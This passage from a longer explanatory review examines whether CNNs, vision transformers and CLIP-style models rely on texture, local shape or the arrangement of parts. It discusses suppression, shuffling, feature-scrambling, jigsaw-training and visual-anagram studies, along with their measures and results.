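| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (ViT version) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

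The researchers conclude from the first three columns that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, not texture. The coarse shuffle disturbs the layout, but a whole ear or muzzle can survive inside one large square, and the ordinary ResNet-50 loses little accuracy. The fine shuffle also cuts through the ears and muzzles but leaves plenty of fur, and the network's accuracy collapses. If fur were enough to identify the animal, accuracy should have stayed high. Filtering the fur lowers accuracy much less. On this view, many of the "texture" answers in the cue-conflict test were responses to local shapes within the textures.

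The same order held in 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Understandably, the exceptions that depended unusually little on local shape included corn, zebras and stone walls. But the filter reduced accuracy more here than on the 16 everyday categories, leaving an average of 62% of it. Texture probably matters more when a network has to separate similar categories. The Chesapeake Bay retriever, a dog breed, was one of the most texture-dependent categories.

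Training makes a difference, but it doesn't help every architecture equally. A modern training recipe more than doubled what ResNet-50 kept after the fine shuffle, while EfficientNet kept only 24% despite elaborate training on far more images.

Some of the gap between people and networks comes from the scoring, which required networks, but not people, to be more than 50% sure of an answer. When the researchers counted each network's top answer regardless of confidence, ConvNeXtV2 kept 75% after the fine shuffle, about the same as people, and the ordinary ResNet-50 kept 36%.

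Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges. To check their effect, Burgert and colleagues laid the edges from a shuffled 8-by-8 grid over the unshuffled photograph. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 54% on these pictures and 7% on the shuffled ones. The false edges alone may therefore account for about half the loss at that grid size, although they also interrupt some real contours. They barely affected ConvNeXtV2, which scored 91% with them but 35% after shuffling, so most of its loss came from the rearrangement.

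### Unequal doses

A bigger problem is that the filter and the shuffle aren't equally strong. Burgert and colleagues measured how much texture and shape remained after each alteration, on a scale where the original photograph scores 1. The filter left 0.52 of the texture and 0.80 of the shape. The fine shuffle left all of the texture but only 0.18 of the shape. A network that depended equally on texture and shape would therefore probably lose more from the shuffle.

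Simple division can't correct for this, because the two scales measure different things. The texture scale measures fine variation in brightness. The shape scale compares edges position by position, so its score drops sharply if a whole picture of a wolf moves five pixels sideways, even though the wolf is as recognisable as before. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue for a common scale based on how much an alteration makes categories harder to tell apart.

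Their scale doesn't depend on any neural network. They describe each image by a fixed set of measurements of its patterns and colours, then find the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories in the original photographs. Separability is the ratio

J = B / W

where B is the spread between the averages of the categories and W is the spread of images around their own category's average. The damage from an alteration is then

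damage = 1 − J(altered) / J(original)

If J falls from 2 to 1, for example, the damage is 0.5. Jiang and colleagues varied the strength of a blur, which removes texture, and of a distortion, which disrupts shape by bending the picture like a rubber sheet. At equal damage, all five CNNs lost more accuracy from the blur than from the distortion. This suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of the earlier conclusion.

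However, the researchers changed the alterations as well as the scale. Bending an image of a wolf leaves its ears and muzzle in one piece, whereas a fine shuffle cuts them up. An ordinary blur also softens contours more than a bilateral filter does. Even before any matching, four of the five CNNs lost more from the blur than from the bending at one representative setting, so the new alterations may explain much of the reversal. The scale also has a weakness, since simple measurements can miss differences that a trained network uses to tell categories apart.

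Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, criticises both the cue-conflict test and the suppression study but still argues that CNNs favour texture. He trained small networks to tell striped squares from dotted circles, a task they could solve using either cue. When he swapped the textures, the networks classified the images by texture, and they also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. He attributes this preference for texture to convolution, but a ViT and a plain network with no convolution also did better with texture alone. The task may have made texture easier to learn. In the texture-only pictures, the pattern also filled the whole image, which he objects to in the cue-conflict test.

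The suppression results are good evidence that an ordinary CNN needs intact local shapes to label photographs reliably, but much weaker evidence that it needs texture less than local shapes.

### Medical and satellite images

The suppression study began because the researchers wanted to compare models trained on everyday photographs with models trained on satellite images, according to *New Study Challenges Long-Held Assumption About How AI “Sees” Images*, an announcement from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind much of the work. The cue-conflict images cover only everyday categories, but researchers can filter or shuffle satellite images too.

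Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five medical and five satellite datasets, and compared them with networks for everyday photographs. They rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as 0 and accuracy on the original images as 1. The satellite networks lost a lot of accuracy without texture on all five datasets, and also lost accuracy without colour. Shuffling reduced their scores less than it did for the everyday-photograph networks. The medical networks varied more. Most depended heavily on colour, which matters for recognising skin lesions and stained tissue, but the chest X-ray network was trained only on grey images.

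All these networks had the same architecture, so the differences must come from the images and the task. Earlier training also mattered, as networks pretrained on ImageNet before learning satellite images lost up to 20% less accuracy when colour or texture was missing. Comparing the effect of one alteration across datasets is safer than comparing the effects of a filter and a shuffle, though the same filter may remove more useful information from an image of a field than from one of a dog. Texture is also a sensible cue for many of these categories. A field or a residential area has no characteristic outline, so relying on texture to recognise one isn't evidence that a network fails to represent whole objects.

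### A separate score for each cue

Kim and colleagues measured sensitivity instead. Their benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, contains 6,000 images in 20 categories, and no image combines conflicting cues. Ten categories, such as clock and hourglass, have a distinctive shape, and the researchers turned photographs of these objects into white contours on a black background. The other ten, such as strawberry and cheetah, have a distinctive surface. For these, they cut patches from the object, away from its edges, and rearranged them into images that show only texture.

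Networks choose from their full list of labels, and the score depends on how high the right one comes:

sensitivity = average of 1 / r

where r is the rank of the right label. A network gets 1 for an image if the right label comes first, 0.5 if it comes second and 0.01 if it comes hundredth. The average over the contour images is its shape sensitivity, and the average over the texture images is its texture sensitivity. A network can thus score high on both or low on both.

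Of the study's 88 human participants, 66 saw the new images and 22 saw the cue-conflict images. The first group identified 99% of the new shapes and 87% of the new textures. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among participants from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.98 for the new shapes and 0.80 for the new textures, compared with 0.73 and 0.29 for the cue-conflict images. The new cues are certainly clearer, but the comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because participants saw each new cue by itself and had to pick the old ones out of a mixture.

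The separate scores reveal differences that the old ratio misses:

| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias on cue-conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN with a 9-by-9-pixel window | 0.05 | 0.72 | 7% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.83 | 0.67 | 21% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary and stylised photographs | 0.73 | 0.51 | 37% |
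| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 74% |
| CMT-B (convolution combined with attention) | 0.89 | 0.62 | 30% |

Modern training greatly improved ResNet-50's recognition of contours and also helped with texture, but its shape bias hardly changed. Adversarial training produced the highest shape bias in the table but nearly the lowest shape sensitivity. Across 32 versions of ResNet-50, those more sensitive to either shape or texture tended to be more accurate on ordinary photographs, so gaining sensitivity to one doesn't seem to require losing sensitivity to the other.

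Shape sensitivity also varied with architecture. CNNs whose filters cover a wider area tended to be more sensitive to shape, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but they differed in other ways too, so the wider filters may not be the cause. Swin-B, a ViT that limits attention to small windows and shifts them from layer to layer, scored 0.80 on shape, compared with 0.72 for a plain ViT of similar size. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to better use of local detail, which a network needs before it can combine the details into a larger form.

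A limitation of this design is that the shape score comes from clocks and hourglasses and the texture score from strawberries and cheetahs, so the two scores never refer to the same object. A network that is good at recognizing the shape of an hourglass may be poor at recognizing the shape of a strawberry. When the researchers included less distinctive categories, training against texture no longer produced a clear shift towards shape. They also judged the benchmark partly by whether it showed the effects they expected from each kind of training, which is reasonable evidence only if those expectations were right.

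### Where the two studies agree and conflict

An ordinary ResNet-50 keeps 80% of its accuracy after the filter and recognises contours about as well as sheets of texture, so both studies contradict the view that it relies almost entirely on texture. Both also show that training can substantially change how much a model uses shape, even when its architecture stays the same. Models trained on images and text lean towards shape in both studies. CLIP's results were the closest to people's in the suppression study, and Kim and colleagues found a clear shape preference in open versions of CLIP.

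Burgert and colleagues found local shape well ahead of texture in the ordinary ResNet-50, while Kim and colleagues found the two almost equal (0.56 and 0.57). Kim's group also applied the suppression measure to their own set of ResNet-50s. It didn't show the shift towards shape that they expected training against texture to produce, and they count this as a failure of the measure.

The two findings need not contradict each other, because a network's reliance on shape can fall as its sensitivity to shape rises. Modern training raised ResNet-50's shape sensitivity from 0.56 to 0.83 in one study and reduced the damage from a fine shuffle in the other. A network that extracts more from each contour fragment should lose less when some fragments are broken. This explains part of the disagreement, but neither study can settle which cue matters more to an ordinary CNN, because one removed unequal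 amounts of the two cues and the other tested them on different objects.

The first of the five requirements is recognition without the usual texture. The contour drawings test this more strictly than the filtered images, because the filter leaves half of the texture signal in place. The CNNs' top label was correct for an average of 46% of the drawings. People identified 99% correctly, but they chose from a much shorter list. CNNs can therefore often recognize objects without the usual texture, though far less reliably than people.

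It is still unclear whether networks meet the second requirement, dependence on the arrangement of the parts. A contour drawing of a clock contains both the small shapes of its hands and their layout, and a network could use either. The coarse shuffle disturbs the layout, but people kept 97% of their accuracy after it. The nine large squares evidently leave enough of the object for even people to recognise it without the usual arrangement.

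## Scrambling the picture

Moving an image's patches around should not change a model's answer if the model only adds up evidence from separate patches, but it should if the model depends on where the ears lie relative to the muzzle. Nine large squares are too coarse to test this well, so researchers have used finer shuffles. They have also scrambled a network's internal activity instead of its input.

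### A network that ignores arrangement

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that has to behave like the simple adder. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which single-pixel filters replace most of the three-by-three ones. Even in the last layer, no filter covers more than a small square of the image, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide depending on the version. BagNet computes a score for every category from each square, then takes the average:

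S(c) = [s₁(c) + s₂(c) + … + s_N(c)] / N

Here s₁(c) is the first square's score for category c, and N is the number of squares. The label is the category with the highest average score.

Suppose a photograph has only four squares, with these scores:

| Square | "Wolf" | "Sled dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Ear | 4 | 1 |
| Muzzle | 3 | 2 |
| Fur | 2 | 2 |
| Snow | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The answer is "wolf". Put the muzzle above the ear and the snow in the middle, and the same numbers go into the same averages, so the answer is still "wolf". (A real BagNet's squares overlap, so cutting up a photograph also creates new squares across the joins.)

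This method works well on ImageNet. The three versions give the right label as their first answer on 41%, 55% and 61% of the images, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). An ordinary ResNet-50 manages about 76%, so a network can reach most of that accuracy with a window that covers about 2% of the picture. BagNet also uses evidence outside the object. It often recognises the tench, a large fish, from fingers against a greenish background, because people in the photographs hold the fish up.

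Brendel and Bethge looked for signs of the same strategy in ordinary networks, which could label photographs in a completely different way. They scrambled photographs by texture synthesis, which builds a new image with the same local patterns in different places. The accuracy of VGG-16, an older CNN, fell only from 90.1% on the original photographs to 79.4% on the scrambled ones, although many of the scrambled ones are hard for people to recognise.

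They also tested whether distant parts of an image affect each other's contribution. In the four-square example, suppose a hidden square scores zero. Hiding the ear lowers the "wolf" average by 1, hiding the muzzle lowers it by 0.75, and hiding both lowers it by the sum, 1.75. The drops usually wouldn't add up this way in a network whose score depends on whether the ear and muzzle fit together. In VGG-16, they nearly did for regions more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks, such as ResNet-152, departed further from the sum, so the simple adder describes VGG-16 better than it describes its successors.

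### Shuffling the patches of a vision transformer

A ViT gets information about where a patch lies only from the position numbers added to the patch's embedding. Shuffling squares that match the ViT's patches leaves every patch intact but gives it the wrong position numbers. A ViT without position numbers would give the same answer before and after the shuffle. It still wouldn't be a BagNet, because attention can make the evidence from an ear depend on whether there is a muzzle somewhere in the picture. Shuffling therefore tests whether a model uses the order of patches, which is a narrower question than whether it combines evidence by simple addition.

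In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) shuffled square pieces within ImageNet photographs and found that DeiT, a family of ViTs trained on labels, kept its accuracy better than CNNs. A version without position numbers still did reasonably well on ordinary photographs and tolerated shuffling better than the standard version. Accuracy on shuffled photographs was highest when the squares matched the model's 196 patches, even though some other shuffles left larger pieces intact. So part of the ViT's apparent tolerance comes from cutting the image where the model already divides it.

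*Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) probably shows the same effect. A ViT with patches 16 pixels wide scored 84.1% on intact photographs. It scored 57.8% when the photographs were divided into squares 32 pixels wide, each containing four whole patches, and the squares were shuffled. With squares 24 pixels wide, whose edges cut through patches, it scored 32.9% and a similar CNN scored 9.2%. The smaller squares also each contain less of the object, so the cuts through patches may not explain all of the ViT's drop from 57.8% to 32.9%.

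Qin and colleagues describe many of these pictures as unrecognisable to people and conclude that ViTs rely on features that people don't use, but they did not test this on people. In another study, people kept about three quarters of their accuracy when images were scrambled into 36 squares, but a 384-pixel image cut into 32-pixel squares has 144. The claim is plausible, but nobody has measured how far people and ViTs differ on these images.

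Two studies from 2026 add measurements for newer uses of these networks. *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?* (2026) shuffled 2,000 photographs from Caltech101, a set of about a hundred object categories. CLIP's accuracy fell as the squares got smaller:

| Width of the squares | CLIP's accuracy | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Intact photograph | 89.7% | 100% |
| 64 pixels | 78.6% | 88% |
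| 32 pixels | 61.4% | 68% |
| 16 pixels | 33.9% | 38% |

Xia, Wang and Li (2026), in *SDCD*, cut pictures into squares and shuffled the squares. They tested a ViT with 16-pixel patches on 500 shuffled ImageNet photographs, and tested whether a larger CLIP model could still match shuffled pictures to their captions. Both networks kept a substantial part of their performance over a range of square sizes. The researchers conclude that such networks have largely become "visual bag-of-words" models, which register what is in a picture but hardly how it is arranged. This conclusion is too strong for CLIP, which lost more than 60% of its accuracy on Caltech101 when the squares were smallest.

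### Why accuracy is hard to interpret

That loss doesn't show that CLIP uses whole objects either. Shuffling also adds false edges and cuts through ears and muzzles, so a model that depends only on complete parts will do worse too. And the shuffled pictures look unlike anything in ordinary training data, so a network may fail on them simply because they are unfamiliar.

High accuracy after shuffling is easier to interpret, but it shows only that the pieces were enough for the task. In an extreme case, *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to identify which image generator had made a picture. When trained and tested on shuffled pictures, the network was right 99.4% of the time with 32-pixel squares and 92.5% with 8-pixel squares. Generators evidently leave traces in small details, so a network can do this task without using larger structures.

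The pieces of an image are also nearly enough for labeling objects, at least in ordinary photographs. Qin and colleagues trained a ViT only on shuffled photographs, and it scored 79.1% on intact ones, a loss of five points. On ImageNet-R, a collection of cartoons and other artistic versions of the same categories, the loss was 17 points. Local detail is less reliable when the style changes, and a network trained only on shuffled images can't use the arrangement of the pieces instead.

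They then tried to discourage ViTs from relying on local detail. Alongside normal training, they showed the network transformed pictures and rewarded it for spreading its confidence evenly over all the labels. Its accuracy on these pictures fell almost to chance, which they describe as more humanlike. With shuffling, accuracy on other tests improved only slightly, by at most about a point on ImageNet-R in the best-trained ViT. This may be because a network can learn to recognise a shuffled picture from its false edges, without learning more about how a wolf's parts fit together.

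The same ambiguity affects a finding about vision-language models. Xia and colleagues asked models whether a named object was in the picture, before and after shuffling. Confidence in "yes" dropped sharply for objects that were present but often rose for absent ones, where on average it came to exceed confidence in "no". They argue that the models recognise real objects by their structure but wrongly report absent ones because of stray textures, such as reporting a cat because of a furry pillow. But both changes would also occur if shuffling only made the picture less informative and the models guessed "yes" when unsure.

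Their method for reducing these false sightings uses the shuffled picture as a warning. At each step of the answer, it computes

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score from the original − α × score from the shuffled picture

so a word loses support if it scores well even without the arrangement. With α at 2, the accuracy of one model, LLaVA-1.5, on a test of object presence rose from 82.9% to about 86%. However, the method also makes the model give more weight to the image in general. With α at 0, which removes the shuffled picture from the calculation, accuracy was already 84.6%. The shuffled picture therefore accounts for only part of the gain.

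### Scrambling the features instead

Scrambling the features a network has extracted from a picture, rather than the picture itself, avoids false edges and broken parts. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022) did this with two networks in sequence in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*. They trained the first CNN with a limited window, from 11 to 227 pixels wide, and froze it. Its output is a grid of features, each describing one small region. A second CNN, whose filters together cover the whole image, then learned to name the object from that grid.

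The researchers trained three versions of the second network. One received the grid in its proper order, one received it in a scrambled order that stayed the same throughout training, and one processed each position separately, so it couldn't combine information from neighbouring positions. If arrangement doesn't matter, all three should do about equally well.

Sketchy, a set of 75,471 human sketches, has outlines but no surface texture. On these sketches, when the first network had a small window, adding the second network improved accuracy a lot with the grid in order, less with the grid scrambled, and only slightly when the second network couldn't combine positions. On photographs of animals, the second network helped little even with the grid in order, and not at all with it scrambled. Results on ImageNet fell in between. The second network therefore learned spatial relations mainly when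 local texture wasn't enough to solve the task.

Farahat and colleagues also took second networks trained on ordered grids and scrambled the grid only at test time. A drop in accuracy could again come from the unfamiliar input as well as the lost layout. As a check, they swapped features only between neighbouring positions, which reduced accuracy much less than scrambling across the whole grid. The larger drop therefore probably came mostly from the lost layout.

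The effect of scrambling varied between ImageNet categories. For the network with the smallest window, the accuracy score after scrambling ranged from 5% to 91% of its original value. Zebras, brain coral and fields of rapeseed, which all have distinctive surfaces, were among the least affected categories, while water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts were among the most. Whether a CNN uses arrangement can therefore depend on the category.

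The spatial relations also extended over only a limited distance. Even for sketches, widening the first network's window beyond 47 pixels, a size that covers only 4% to 5% of the image, had little further effect. In another test, the researchers cropped pictures step by step to find the smallest piece that each network still recognised. The network with the widest window needed the smallest pieces, such as a zebra's face or a patch of its stripes. It had apparently used its wide view to learn larger and more distinctive parts. The researchers found no evidence that any of these CNNs captured the global shape of an object.

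### Finding the intact picture

Object naming is a poor test of whether a network has information about arrangement, because the network may not need that information to name the object. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a task without labels, the Distorted Spatial Relationship Testbench. Each trial has a photograph and two synthetic versions that keep its local patterns but randomise the layout. The network's choice is the image whose embedding differs most from the other two, so chance accuracy is 33%. For comparison, 32 people saw the three images for 800 milliseconds and chose "the most different", over 16,800 trials in total.

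Most networks trained on labels did worse than people. CLIP and MAE, which learns by filling in missing patches, did much better, and some of these models beat the human average. Architecture mattered less than training. ViTs trained on labels had no consistent advantage over CNNs, and ConvNeXt, a CNN, improved greatly with MAE-style training. Training these models further on ImageNet labels lowered their scores.

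The loss seems to happen late in the network. In ViTs trained on labels, some attention components in the earlier layers scored almost 100%, but the scores fell towards the output. In MAE models, the scores stayed high throughout. Jarvers and Neumann found a similar late loss in some CNNs. Li and colleagues recovered much of the lost sensitivity by keeping only the strongest 20% of responses, a method that had earlier made CNNs rely more on shape. This raised one fine-tuned model's score from 69.8% to 94.6%.

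These scores may overstate how much the models represent about layout. Texture synthesis starts from random noise and adjusts it step by step, and the researchers stopped after 10 steps instead of 100 to save time. The two synthetic images could therefore share leftover noise or other flaws that the photograph lacks, and a network might group them because of these flaws. Near-perfect scores early in the network would be equally consistent with this explanation and with sensitivity to arrangement.

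Activity inside MAE models is separate evidence. Li and colleagues showed a ViT the Kanizsa triangle, in which three discs with wedges cut out make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. In certain attention components, the main pattern of activity separated the triangle from its background. When the researchers turned the discs so that the wedges no longer lined up, the triangle disappeared from the activity, as it does for people. The model also tended to treat bulging shapes as objects and hollow ones as background, as people do. Its activity grouped squares that were close together.

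This activity resembles the grouping that Gestalt psychologists described, and false edges or synthesis flaws can't explain it. But the researchers chose which components to display, and they call the link between this activity and sensitivity to layout correlational. They didn't test whether the model's output depends on the illusory triangle.

### Texture-like responses in the human brain

Human vision complicates the comparison, because parts of the brain also respond to objects much as if they were textures. In *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022) gave people a similar task, finding one natural image among synthetic ones that had the same complex features in scrambled positions. People did this easily, but the researchers couldn't identify the natural image from recorded activity in brain regions that specialise in categories such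 as faces or places. CNNs trained on ImageNet also failed to pick it out.

The recordings could predict how people sorted images into categories, so noise doesn't seem to be the reason. When the researchers weighted the responses differently for each image, the weighted responses were more selective for the natural arrangement. These regions contained the information, but a simple comparison of their overall activity didn't reveal it.

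By contrast, Farahat and colleagues cite other brain experiments that found areas where activity falls as the picture becomes more scrambled. Those experiments cut the pictures into squares, which also damages the parts, so the fall in activity may not come from the lost arrangement. In any case, texture-like activity at one stage of a system doesn't rule out a representation of whole objects in the system overall. For example, if an embedding from one layer of a network doesn't separate an intact wolf from a scrambled one, a later computation may still do so.

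### Training on jigsaws

Researchers have also turned scrambling into a training task, in which a model has to work out where the pieces belong. *Agentic Jigsaw Interaction Learning for Enhancing Visual Perception and Reasoning* (2025) reports that, before training, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved only 9.5% of four-piece puzzles and 0.4% of nine-piece ones. In the four-piece puzzles, it put 29% of the pieces in the right place, close to the 25% expected from random placement. After training, it solved 82.8% of the four-piece puzzles and 20.8% of the nine-piece ones. This is a small model from 2025, so larger and newer models may start from a much higher level.

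Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Jigsaw Post-Training Improves MLLMs*, tested whether the skill carries over to other tasks. They trained the same model on nine-piece puzzles made from 118,000 photographs. The model answered with a list of positions. The reward was 1 for a perfect solution, 0.2 times the share of correctly placed pieces for a partly correct one, and 0 for an impossible answer, such as one that used the same position twice. Without the partial reward, the model failed to learn the nine-piece task.

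Accuracy rose on all 13 of their image benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP | Fine visual detail | 54.7% | 60.7% |
| DA-2K | Which of two points is nearer | 54.5% | 60.4% |
| VSR | Spatial relations between objects | 77.7% | 80.4% |
| Winoground | Matching pictures to captions with the same words in a different order | 37.0% | 39.0% |

Training on four-piece puzzles helped less, as did training the model to copy correct solutions instead of rewarding its own attempts. Copying solutions also lowered its scores on two benchmarks. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvements to the need to attend to detail within each piece and reason about how the pieces relate.

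A model can also solve a jigsaw by matching lines and colours across the cuts, without recognising the object. For a video version of the task, the researchers trimmed the ends of each clip so that the model couldn't rely on matching neighbouring frames, but they left no gap between the pieces of a photograph. The gains on other benchmarks suggest that the model learned something more general than edge matching, but the largest gains were in fine detail and depth. Winoground and a similar caption test showed gains of only one to two points, and these tests mostly concern relations between objects rather than the arrangement of parts within an object.

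## Keeping the parts and changing the whole

Other tests rearrange an object's parts less drastically than shuffling does. Some move a few large parts and leave each one mostly intact, while others rearrange the pieces to form a different object.

### Rearranged silhouettes

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) first tested AlexNet and VGG-19, two early CNNs trained on ImageNet labels, on pictures that lacked the object's usual surface. Neither network's first answer was right for any of 20 glass figurines or 40 outline drawings. A glass otter, for example, was classified as "oxygen mask". Results were better for black silhouettes. VGG-19's top five answers included the right name for 20 of 40, so it must have used some information about form.

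VGG-19's mistakes led the researchers to propose that CNNs recognise short stretches of contour and ignore how these fit together. One silhouette showed a bear with its outline simplified to mostly straight lines. People still saw a bear, but the network's guesses included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which have straight edges but otherwise look nothing like a bear. The network also did better on man-made objects (13 of 20) than on animals (7 of 20). The proposal would explain this difference, since a hammer has a distinctive claw, whereas many animals have similar legs and backs.

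To test this, they took six silhouettes that VGG-19 recognised: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. In one version they moved the parts around, and in the other they kept the layout but gave the outline a sawtooth edge. Ten people saw each version and wrote down what they thought it was.

| | Parts rearranged | Sawtooth edge |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 (right name in its top five) | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
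| People, after one second | 28% | 92% |
| People, with unlimited time | 37% | 97% |

(The paper's text gives 23% for the first human figure, but its results for the six objects average 28%.)

People and the network show opposite patterns, which fits the proposal well. But the test used only one network and six pictures, chosen because the network already recognised them. Moving the parts also had some effect on VGG-19. On average, it gave the right name 2.26 times as much probability before the change as after. The sawtooth result is harder to interpret because a jagged edge adds many small corners. VGG-19 often labelled these pictures as curly-haired dogs such as poodles, so it may have mistaken the edge for fur, which would hide any use it made of the overall shape.

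### Frankenstein figures

Nicholas Baker and James Elder changed the images more uniformly. They cut an animal's silhouette across the middle, flipped the lower half left to right and rejoined the halves, so that a wolf's hind legs end up under its head. York University's *Study* (2022), the press release on this work, calls these figures "Frankensteins" and reports that they confuse people but not CNNs. Changes to training and architecture meant to make the networks more brain-like did not help. None of the networks could accurately predict which individual pictures people would get right or wrong.

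People seem to process local and configural shape separately. Samet (2025), in *Investigating Local and Configural Shape Processing with Steady State Visual Evoked Potentials*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of people looking at altered silhouettes. A brief response at the back of the head was sensitive to local shape, while a more sustained response over the right temporal cortex was sensitive to changes in configuration.

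The Frankenstein test has some limitations. Flipping half of a symmetrical shape, such as a frog seen from above, changes nothing. Each half also stays intact, so a network could recognise a wolf from the arrangement of its ears, brow and muzzle without using its legs.

A bigger problem, which also affects tests with shuffled photographs, is that doing worse counts as the humanlike response, but a network may do worse simply because the picture is unfamiliar. A better test would be one that a model can pass only by using how the parts are arranged.

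### Is the whole the sum of the parts?

In *For deep networks, the whole equals the sum of the parts*, Kellman, Baker and colleagues (2023) argue from this line of work that CNNs are more sensitive than people to local image properties but don't discover or encode abstract relations, and that networks need additional machinery to do so. Shape is one such relation. A square can be made of lines or green dots, and it is a square only because of how they are arranged.

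Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023), in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, describe a simple demonstration. After learning to tell squares from circles, CNNs classified a square as a circle if its sides consisted of small curved pieces. The researchers then tried to teach CNNs three other relations:

- **Same or different.** The networks had to decide whether two blobs had the same shape. When only AlexNet's last layer could change, it scored 54%, barely above chance. Retraining every layer helped with familiar shapes, but performance on new shapes was near chance.
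- **Inside or outside.** The networks had to decide whether a dot lay inside a closed figure. With every layer retrained they reached 74%, and about 66% on new kinds of figure. Follow-up tests suggested that they were using some other cue.
- **More or fewer sides.** The networks had to decide which of two polygons had more sides. They learned this for polygons with three to five sides, but were at chance with six to ten.

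People learned all three relations from relatively few examples and applied them to new figures without difficulty.

These are clear failures, but the slogan about wholes and parts goes too far. It is literally true of BagNet, which averages the evidence from small squares. It is less true of deeper CNNs such as ResNet-152, whose responses to distant regions together aren't simply the sum of their responses to each one. Networks can also learn to use the arrangement of parts when the task requires it. In *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition*, Jang, Sinha and Boix trained networks on composite letters using either configural or local cues, and found that configural cues supported robust generalisation. The experiments on relations tested only CNNs, so their results may not apply to ViTs.

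### Two animals from sixteen squares

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, by Fenil Doshi and three colleagues at Harvard, describes a test that a model can pass only by using the arrangement of a picture's parts. Each item is a pair of pictures made from the same 16 squares. For example, one set of squares forms a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

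The pictures come from a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise in steps, as Imagen does. Normally it works towards one text description. Here it works towards two at once:

1. Divide a canvas of noise into a grid of four by four squares, and choose a random new order for them.
2. Have the model estimate what part of the canvas is noise, on the assumption that the picture shows a wolf.
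3. Put the squares in the new order, and have the model estimate the noise again, on the assumption that the picture shows an elephant.
4. Return the second estimate to the original order, add it to the first, and use the total to remove a little noise from the canvas.
5. Repeat until the picture is clean.

As a formula, the noise estimate at each step is

total = N(x, "wolf") + P⁻¹[N(P(x), "elephant")]

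where x is the canvas, N is the model's estimate of the noise, P puts the squares in the new order and P⁻¹ puts them back. Every brushstroke therefore has to suit both animals. The process first produces a picture 64 pixels wide and then a more detailed one 256 pixels wide, so each finished square is 64 pixels across. All the descriptions ask for simple black paint on a grey background, which means that fur, skin and scenery give little away.

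The set covers nine animals: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. It has 144 pictures in 72 pairs. There are also 72 ways to choose two different animals from the nine when order matters (9 × 8).

A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly:

Configural Shape Score (CSS) = pairs with both answers right / all pairs

Random guessing is right one time in nine for each picture, so it gets both right one time in 81, or 1.2% of the time. A model that ignores the order of the squares gives the same answer to both pictures, and since the right answers differ, its CSS is zero. It could still name half of the 144 pictures correctly, which is why the score counts pairs.

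### Results for 86 networks

Consider a ViT-B/16, the Base-size ViT with 16-pixel patches, trained on ImageNet labels. It got 17 of the 72 pairs right, so its CSS is 17/72, or 23.6%. With so few pairs, chance matters. The standard error of a proportion p from n items is

√[p(1 − p)/n] = √[0.236 × 0.764/72] ≈ 0.05

or five percentage points. The network's score on a much larger set of similar pairs could plausibly lie anywhere from about 14% to 34%. A gap of three or four pairs between two models therefore means very little. The researchers later made 1,440 pairs, which would cut this error to about one point, and tested all 86 networks again. The old and new scores had a correlation of 0.99, so the overall ranking is reliable.

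The table shows some of the original scores, with the number of pairs worked out from the percentages.

| Network | Training | Pairs right (of 72) | CSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel window | Labels | 2 | 3% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel window | Labels | 1 | 1% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel window | Labels | 4 | 6% |
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 12 | 17% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 17 | 24% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | Self-distillation | 44 | 61% |
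| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Image-text matching | 56 | 78% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Image-text matching | 56 | 78% |

SigLIP and EVA-CLIP are relatives of CLIP. Two of the networks are ViT-B/16s, one trained on labels and the other SigLIP. Their ImageNet accuracy is almost the same (76% and 75%, respectively), but their CSS differs by 54 points, far more than sampling error could produce. Two networks can thus label photographs about equally well and differ greatly in how well they use the arrangement of parts.

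For the human baseline, participants saw each of the 144 pictures for 750 milliseconds, followed by half a second of visual noise, and then chose one of nine icons. The paper shows the result only as a dashed line on a chart, without giving a number, and describes it as approximate. The best networks come close to that line.

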